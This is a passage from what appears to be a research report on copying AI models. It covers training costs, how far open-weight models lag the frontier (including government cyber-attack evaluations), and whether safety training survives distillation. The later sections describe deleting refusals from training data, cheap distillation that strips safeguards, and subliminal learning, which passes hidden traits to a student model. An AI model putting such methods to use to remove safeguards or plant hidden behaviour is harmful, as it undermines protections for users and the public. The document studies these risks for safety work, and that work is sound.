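| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

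The raters had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself 83% of the time. The copies also almost always adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone. Asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one copy gave an answer that was laid out like ChatGPT's but entirely wrong in content.

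Using larger base models improved the test scores, but adding more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training and modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They noted that better ways of collecting data, or using ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning, might have produced stronger copies.

### Cheap reasoning models

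In January 2025, the NovaSky team at Berkeley fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. The team generated worked solutions with QwQ, another open-weight Alibaba model, and discarded any with a wrong final answer or code that failed its tests. It then rewrote the rest in a uniform format with a small OpenAI model. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* reports that training on the resulting 17,000 examples took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost under $450.

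The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. o1-preview scored 40.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. A comparison published a few weeks later lists o1-preview at 44.6%, which would put o1-preview slightly ahead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, the model scored 56.8% and o1-preview scored 75.2%.

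That comparison comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used even less data. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. From these they chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $21 at $3 per chip-hour. The model scored 50.0% on AIME, and 56.7% when the researchers made it keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

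Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen set to be correct, so the model probably learned to work through problems at length using mathematics it already knew, rather than learning much mathematics from the examples. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning.

DeepSeek matched o1 by a different method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each answer a reward r, which depends on whether the final result is correct and the format is right. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage A, which compares its reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

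Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. It also needs problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without worked solutions from people or a stronger model.

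The result, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning to produce R1. In Muennighoff and colleagues' table, R1 scores higher than o1 on AIME (79.8% to 74.4%) but lower on GPQA (71.5% to 77.3%). Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

These results overturn part of the 2023 study, which listed problem solving and coding among the abilities that imitation doesn't improve. A few thousand examples were enough for large gains in mathematics when the base model was much stronger and the examples were worked solutions instead of ordinary chat. The results also support the study's other main finding, that the base model matters most. NovaSky saw only modest gains and a lot of repetitive text when it tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

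### What the prices leave out

The table gives the published efforts in order of date.

| Target and date of the copy | Method | Stated cost | What the cost counts | What the copy matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (OpenGPT-2) | Retraining | About $50,000 | Cloud computing for the training run | Prediction of text on most test sets |
| text-davinci-003, March 2023 (Alpaca) | Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on the target's answers | Under $600 | The target's answers and one fine-tuning run | Authors' preferences on short everyday requests |
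| GPT-2, July 2024 | Retraining | $672 | 24 hours on eight H100s | GPT-2's level on limited tests |
| Leading general models, December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | Retraining | $5.6 million | Chip time for the final run, at $2 an hour | Near-frontier scores on some benchmarks |
| o1-preview, January 2025 (Sky-T1) | Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on QwQ's answers | Under $450 | One fine-tuning run | Competition maths and harder coding problems, but not science |
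| o1-preview, January 2025 (s1) | Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on Gemini's answers | 26 minutes on 16 H100s (about $21) | One fine-tuning run | Competition maths, but not science |
| o1, January 2025 (R1) | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3-Base | $294,000 | Chip time after pre-training, at $2 an hour | Competition maths, and most of the science score |
| GPT-2, January 2026 (nanochat) | Retraining | $73 | Three hours on eight H100s | Average score on 22 benchmarks |
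| GPT-2, March 2026 (nanochat) | Retraining | $48 | Two hours on eight H100s | Average score on 22 benchmarks |

None of these figures includes salaries, and the cheapest ones leave out the most. Alpaca, Sky-T1 and s1 all started from a base model that a large company had trained and given away. Alpaca's price does include generating the teacher model's answers, which made up most of the total. The $450 for Sky-T1 leaves out the cost of running QwQ, rewriting its solutions and running trials with smaller models. The 26 minutes for s1 leave out 59,029 requests to Gemini, fewer than 2% of which were used in the final training run, and the use of a Claude model to grade attempts at the questions.

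Even in a small project, failed experiments can cost more than the final run, so a method that was expensive to find can be cheap to repeat. In its first search, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20. Those two days cost about $1,150 if the agent had one of the usual eight-chip machines to itself. The search shortened a training run by 0.22 hours, which saves $5 per run.

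R1's cost depends heavily on which expenses are counted. The $294,000 figure, from the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, covers only DeepSeek's work after pre-training. Josephson reports that the base model took another 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's spending on experiments isn't public. The calculation below assumes it was twice the cost of the final run, because Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs. It also assumes a staff of 100 for a year at $150,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for junior researchers at DeepSeek.

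| Item | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training after the base model (narrow count) | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Final run for the base model | $5.6 million | $5.9 million |
| Experiments (assumed) | $11.2 million | $17 million |
| Staff (assumed) | $15 million | $32 million |

Adding only the cost of the base model makes R1 20 times as expensive, and the full count is more than 100 times the narrow count. The last two rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even so, $32 million would be far less than the $500 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

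Which costs to count depends on who is doing the copying. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3-Base and a description of its method, so a skilled group starting from those might spend closer to $294,000 than to $32 million. A group with no open base model would also have to pay for most of the other items in the table. Fine-tuned copies will therefore stay cheap only as long as companies keep publishing strong base models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, whose Qwen models underlie both Sky-T1 and s1, has shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

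### Small copies keep the maths and lose the science

DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples and published the weights. The table gives the scores Epoch AI lists for these models and those Muennighoff and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained on R1's answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

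| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |

The smallest student does about as well on both mathematics tests as a Qwen model more than 20 times its size. On GPQA, a four-choice science test, it scores 15 points below that model and only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on R1's worked solutions made up for the student's smaller size in mathematics but not in science. The student also falls further behind R1 on harder mathematics problems. It keeps most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than AIME, but little more than a third of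 R1's score on AIME.

More training examples don't close the gap in science either. The 32-billion-parameter student was trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, which is the same size. It scores 16 points higher on AIME, a math test, but only 2.5 points higher on GPQA, a science test. The comparison is rough because the two models had different teacher models.

Letting a copy reason for longer is unlikely to supply the facts it lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some models distilled from R1, and found that extra reasoning was not an effective way to improve answers that depend on knowledge.

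Reproducing a wide range of skills is expensive, even when a program can check each one. NovaSky's model reached 43.3% on AIME after training on only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems. When the team added coding examples, the score fell to 36.7%, and they needed a new mix with harder problems of both kinds to restore it. A copier who wants many skills has to collect good data for each and keep training on one from weakening another. DeepSeek-V3, the only copy in the cost table that approached the frontier across a wide range of tasks, is also by far the most expensive.

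For fixed-capability targets, this suggests that some dangerous abilities will be cheaper to copy than others. A program can check whether an attack on a test computer succeeded, so a developer could automatically filter a teacher's answers or reward a student's attempts, as NovaSky and DeepSeek did with mathematics and code. Checking instructions for growing a pathogen takes laboratory work, and giving useful help with growing one also requires a lot of factual knowledge. These obstacles offer only partial protection, because a copier may not need broad knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues closed almost two-thirds of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT on one test of facts with 6,000 well-chosen questions.

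## How far behind the frontier are the copies?

Open-weight models usually match the scores of the best closed models three to ten months later, depending on the test. This delay, called the capability lag, runs from the day a closed model first reaches a score to the day an open-weight model matches it.

Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for copies. Many, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, owe a lot to original work, and some come from leading companies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. They are also not all cheap to train. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly twice as many as GPT-4. The lag also depends on when developers choose to release the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. The figures below therefore show how long it takes until anyone can download a model with a given level of ability.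 A developer that keeps its own model closed may reach that level sooner.

### From a score to a number of months

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These are some of the scores it published in May 2026:

| Model | Weights | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
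| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so the closed frontier had passed its level by 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was released. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a lag of about five months. Its score of 151.6 was then 6.1 points below the closed frontier's 157.7. Three days later, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8 points.

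The scores are uncertain, however. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every score. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Suppose that, by this test, Kimi K2.6 has caught up with GPT-5.2, which is 2.1 points ahead, but not with GPT-5.3 Codex, which is 4.3 points ahead. The last day on which no closed model was significantly better would then be 4 February 2026, and the lag would be only two and a half months.

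The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows every day until a better open model appears. If Kimi K2.6 was still the best open model on 28 May, its lag by the stricter count had grown from 153 days to 191. Studies that measure the lag on the day an open model comes out therefore tend to report shorter lags than studies that average over every day.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, or six months without the allowance for uncertainty. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure therefore depends heavily on how generously one defines catching up.

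In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points. The increase to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months is well inside that interval and the October study averaged over score levels instead of days. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

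### Is the lag getting shorter?

Other measurements from 2026 differ on the trend. One analysis of 17 benchmarks compared when closed and open models first passed each score threshold, usually set every five percentage points. R1, for example, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. The analysis found that open models currently lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. On both, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Some of the older scores came from the developers themselves, and deciding which comparisons were fair took a lot of judgement.

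Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That trend is based on only three points, and it depends on where they drew the boundaries between eras and which model they took as the start of each.

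Extrapolating from a single index is also risky. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this date very seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement in the index came from coding. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

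Progress comes in jumps, so the gap can change a lot within a few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five ECI points on 1 September, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. By late October, the closed frontier had moved up again. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and two other closed models scored higher.

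A related measure is how long it takes for frontier performance to become available on a home computer. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts this lag at a year or less, based on an August 2025 study of models that fit on a consumer graphics card. The lag matters for safety because people who run a model at home don't need a cloud company that could notice what they are doing.

### Cyber capabilities

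The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested how well open models carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI reported that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest required no security training and the hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

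The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

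The open models were also much cheaper to run. This table compares the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, at the prices their developers advertise:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 45 |

A full 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help with steps that the model completes only occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete.

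CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks. It places the model's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6, about four months behind, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, about six months behind. CAISI gets these rankings from a statistical model that psychologists developed for human exams. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

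pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates model ability and task difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the leading model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance of solving it.

By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI had built a version of its index for cyber ability alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the long end of AISI's range, even though the model is newer. One possible reason is that the frontier jumped in the meantime. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest gains in cyber ability it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview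 and from GPT-5.5, and it warned that its July result didn't show whether open models would repeat them. Epoch AI and AISI also used different tests, which could explain the difference.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from developers training their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. GLM-5.2 is a good example. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. On that test, then, the same model is more than four months behind. CAISI's scores, in per cent, show how much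 the gap depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
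| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 is 1.4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test but 36 points behind on PortBench. Training aimed at public benchmarks can't fully explain the difference, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 gets only about half of GPT-5.5's score on it. PortBench and ExploitBench are also harder than the mathematics test, which leaves more room for a better model to score higher.

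Longer tasks seem to favour closed models too. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Mozilla's analysis points the other way. It found a lag of only about 4.4 months on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time.

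Closed models may also be further ahead than public comparisons suggest, because companies don't release everything they have. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If a company finishes a model four months before release and an open model matches it four months after release, the open model is eight months behind what the company's own researchers had. That longer lag matters for judging which laboratory is ahead, but the lag from release is more relevant to misuse by outsiders, who couldn't use the model earlier.

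Some errors make the lag look too long. People who run private benchmarks often use independent hosting companies to keep their questions from the model's developer, but those companies sometimes run open models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

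Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around its models. A criminal group that downloads Kimi K3 would have to build its own products or do without them.

### Will the gap close?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that it will, even if the leading companies keep increasing their spending. The argument starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates a model's loss L to its training compute C:

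L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

The paper uses A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

The paper then compares a fixed-budget developer with a leader whose spending grows every year. The difference between their losses after t years is:

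ΔL(t) = A × [(gₐ × gₕ)ᵗ × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(gᵢ × gₐ × gₕ)ᵗ × C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that both start with. The yearly growth factors are gₐ = 2.8 for algorithms, gₕ = 1.4 for chips and gᵢ = 3.57 for the leader's spending. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9x a year and the leader's grows 14x. With a starting budget of $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives these results:

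| Years | Difference in loss | Time since the leader had the smaller developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, while the lag in time keeps growing. After 20 years, the smaller developer is nearly a decade behind, but a decade of progress at that point barely reduces loss. A lag in time can therefore grow while the difference in ability disappears, so a stable lag of four months doesn't show that the difference in ability is stable.

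The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years. One limitation given in the paper is that its argument applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and computer-generated training data may let the leaders develop new abilities, and small differences in loss may correspond to large differences in skill. The paper's data are mixed. Models at a fixed price per token were catching up on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, but a comparison by model size suggested that the gap was constant or growing.

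Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. The paper shares three authors with *Meek Models* and extends its argument more than it rejects it. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing developer eventually shrinks to zero. In symbols, if P(C) is the performance that compute C buys, then for any growth rates b > a > 1:

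P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, is meek as long as more compute never makes performance worse. Both developers approach the limit, so the gap between them eventually almost disappears. CAISI's mathematics results already look like this.

When a performance measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. (The theorem also requires the growth to be fairly regular.) With the growth rates from *Meek Models*, a measure that grows exactly as fast as log log C leaves a permanent gap of about 0.66, and one that grows as fast as log C leaves a gap that widens by 1.27 every year.

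The same ability can often be measured in both ways. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model fails each step independently with probability ε, and that it has to complete the whole task with probability q. The longest task it can manage has about this many steps:

n ≈ −log(q) / ε

A model that fails 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps, though the success rate per step rises by only half a percentage point. As error rates approach zero, the difference in success per step between two developers' models disappears, while the ratio between the longest tasks they can manage keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. A cheap model will eventually be good enough for that engineer.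 For a second engineer, who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, a more expensive model will always be better.

Fogelson and colleagues add that even on a measure with an upper limit, the gap first grows and then shrinks, so the leaders may pull further ahead for years before the others catch up. Current compute figures suggest that followers are falling behind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in April 2026. That is about 2.2x growth a year, against 5x for frontier models. If algorithms improve 3x a year for everyone, DeepSeek's effective compute grows 6.7x a year and the frontier's 15x, so DeepSeek would fall about three and a half months further behind every year. If algorithms improved 10x a year, it would still fall more than two months further behind every year.

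The measured lags show at most part of this. The 17-benchmark analysis found a growing lag since January 2025, but Dborin found a flat one, and AISI's cyber tests showed a shorter one. Followers may be making up for their lack of compute by distilling stronger models and adopting published methods. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which was six and a half months older. Kimi K2.5 was trained on about a ninetieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. That estimate is speculative and Grok 4 was unusually inefficient, so the typical compute saving is probably much smaller. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, the lag could grow once leading companies find ways to prevent distillation.

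For dangerous capabilities, the choice of measure depends on the harm. If a harm requires only a fixed level of capability, the measure effectively has a limit, because cheap models will eventually reach that level however far ahead the leaders are. Fogelson and colleagues point out that other harms may grow without limit, for example in the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of each attack. They add that some harms may depend on who is ahead at the time, as when an attacker has to adapt to an active defender.

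## Does a copy inherit the original's safety training?

If copies inherited refusals along with abilities, a few careful laboratories could protect everyone, because any model trained on their models' answers would also decline dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it gave no measurements and has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying. Experiments by others mostly support its view, but they also show that a copy can pick up behaviour that nobody can see in the training text.

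### What the student sees

In distillation, the copier chooses which prompts to send and which answers to keep. Coding problems rarely draw a refusal, so a student model's training data will contain few refusals if it is built from them. The copier can delete any refusals before training.

Copiers often start with a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. The student model can lose these refusals and also fail to learn the teacher's.

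### Safety before and after distillation

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% for the original Llama to 46.0% for DeepSeek's version. On requests to misuse a tool that runs code, it fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. R1 itself scored 51.6% and 49.6%, so DeepSeek's version was less safe than both R1 and the original Llama on both tests. R1 was a poor source of safe behaviour compared with OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 70.1% and 95.4%.

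Students also lose safety when the teacher has had careful safety training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Distillation raised the Llama student's rate of compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety test, from 12% to 40%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, with no teacher, raised it only to 23%, but did about as much damage as distillation to Qwen on HarmBench and to Gemma on another test, SORRY-Bench. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from further training of any kind.

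The format of the training text also mattered a great deal. Those results come from training in the chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. Training on plain text instead hardly changed Qwen's compliance and raised Gemma's by 3 points rather than 35. Llama's still rose to 30%, and all three students gained less in usefulness.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) describes the cheapest example. For about $12, Jahan and Sun trained a Llama 3 model, the student, on the answers a medical model, the teacher, gave to harmless questions. On 50 harmful medical prompts, an automatic classifier judged 86% of the student's answers unsafe, against 66% for the teacher and 46% for the untuned Llama. In a larger test of 5,000 prompts the differences were smaller, with 65% for the student, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the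 untuned Llama. The teacher was not very safe itself, and on one of two measures of similarity in meaning, the untuned Llama's answers were closer to the teacher's than the student's were. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety than that somebody can copy a good medical model for $12.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe or harmful responses in these studies and in one that points the other way.

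| Study | Model before distillation | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | AirBench | 47.1 | 54.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Misuse of a code tool | 29.6 | 56.8 |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 |
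| Jahan and Sun | Llama 3 8B | 5,000 medical prompts | 47.7 | 65.3 |
| China Unicom | Six Qwen and Llama models (average) | Risky questions in Chinese | 5.6 | 3.1 |

The last row comes from *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom (2025), who tested all six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The average combines a fall in harmful answers from the four models that gave some before distillation and a rise from the two that gave none. Four of the six also got worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, with the largest fall from 92% to 82%.

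A developer that wants a safer student model can usually train one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the R1 models on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with worked reasoning, and the models then refused more often without a notable loss of reasoning ability. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training one of the R1 students on data from a Qwen3 model improved its safety by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the student learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals.

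Distillation can make a model less safe even when it is meant to make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to use OpenAI's o1-mini to teach other models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The student models became less safe. Jailbreaks had worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time, and the paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that distillation magnified this small weakness.

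### Subliminal learning

All this assumes that a student learns only what its training text shows. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model.

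Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, some change to the teacher, such as a new preference, moves its weights by a small amount δ. On any given input, this shifts the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η towards the teacher's output, using squared error as the loss, its weights move by:

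Δθ = η JᵀJδ

The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is then:

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments mostly support the finding that a shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found only weak transfer between different models. Among the runs that beat every control, the student's preference typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but by less than 1 point when their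 starting weights and the order of their training data differed. These models were small, with at most about a billion parameters.

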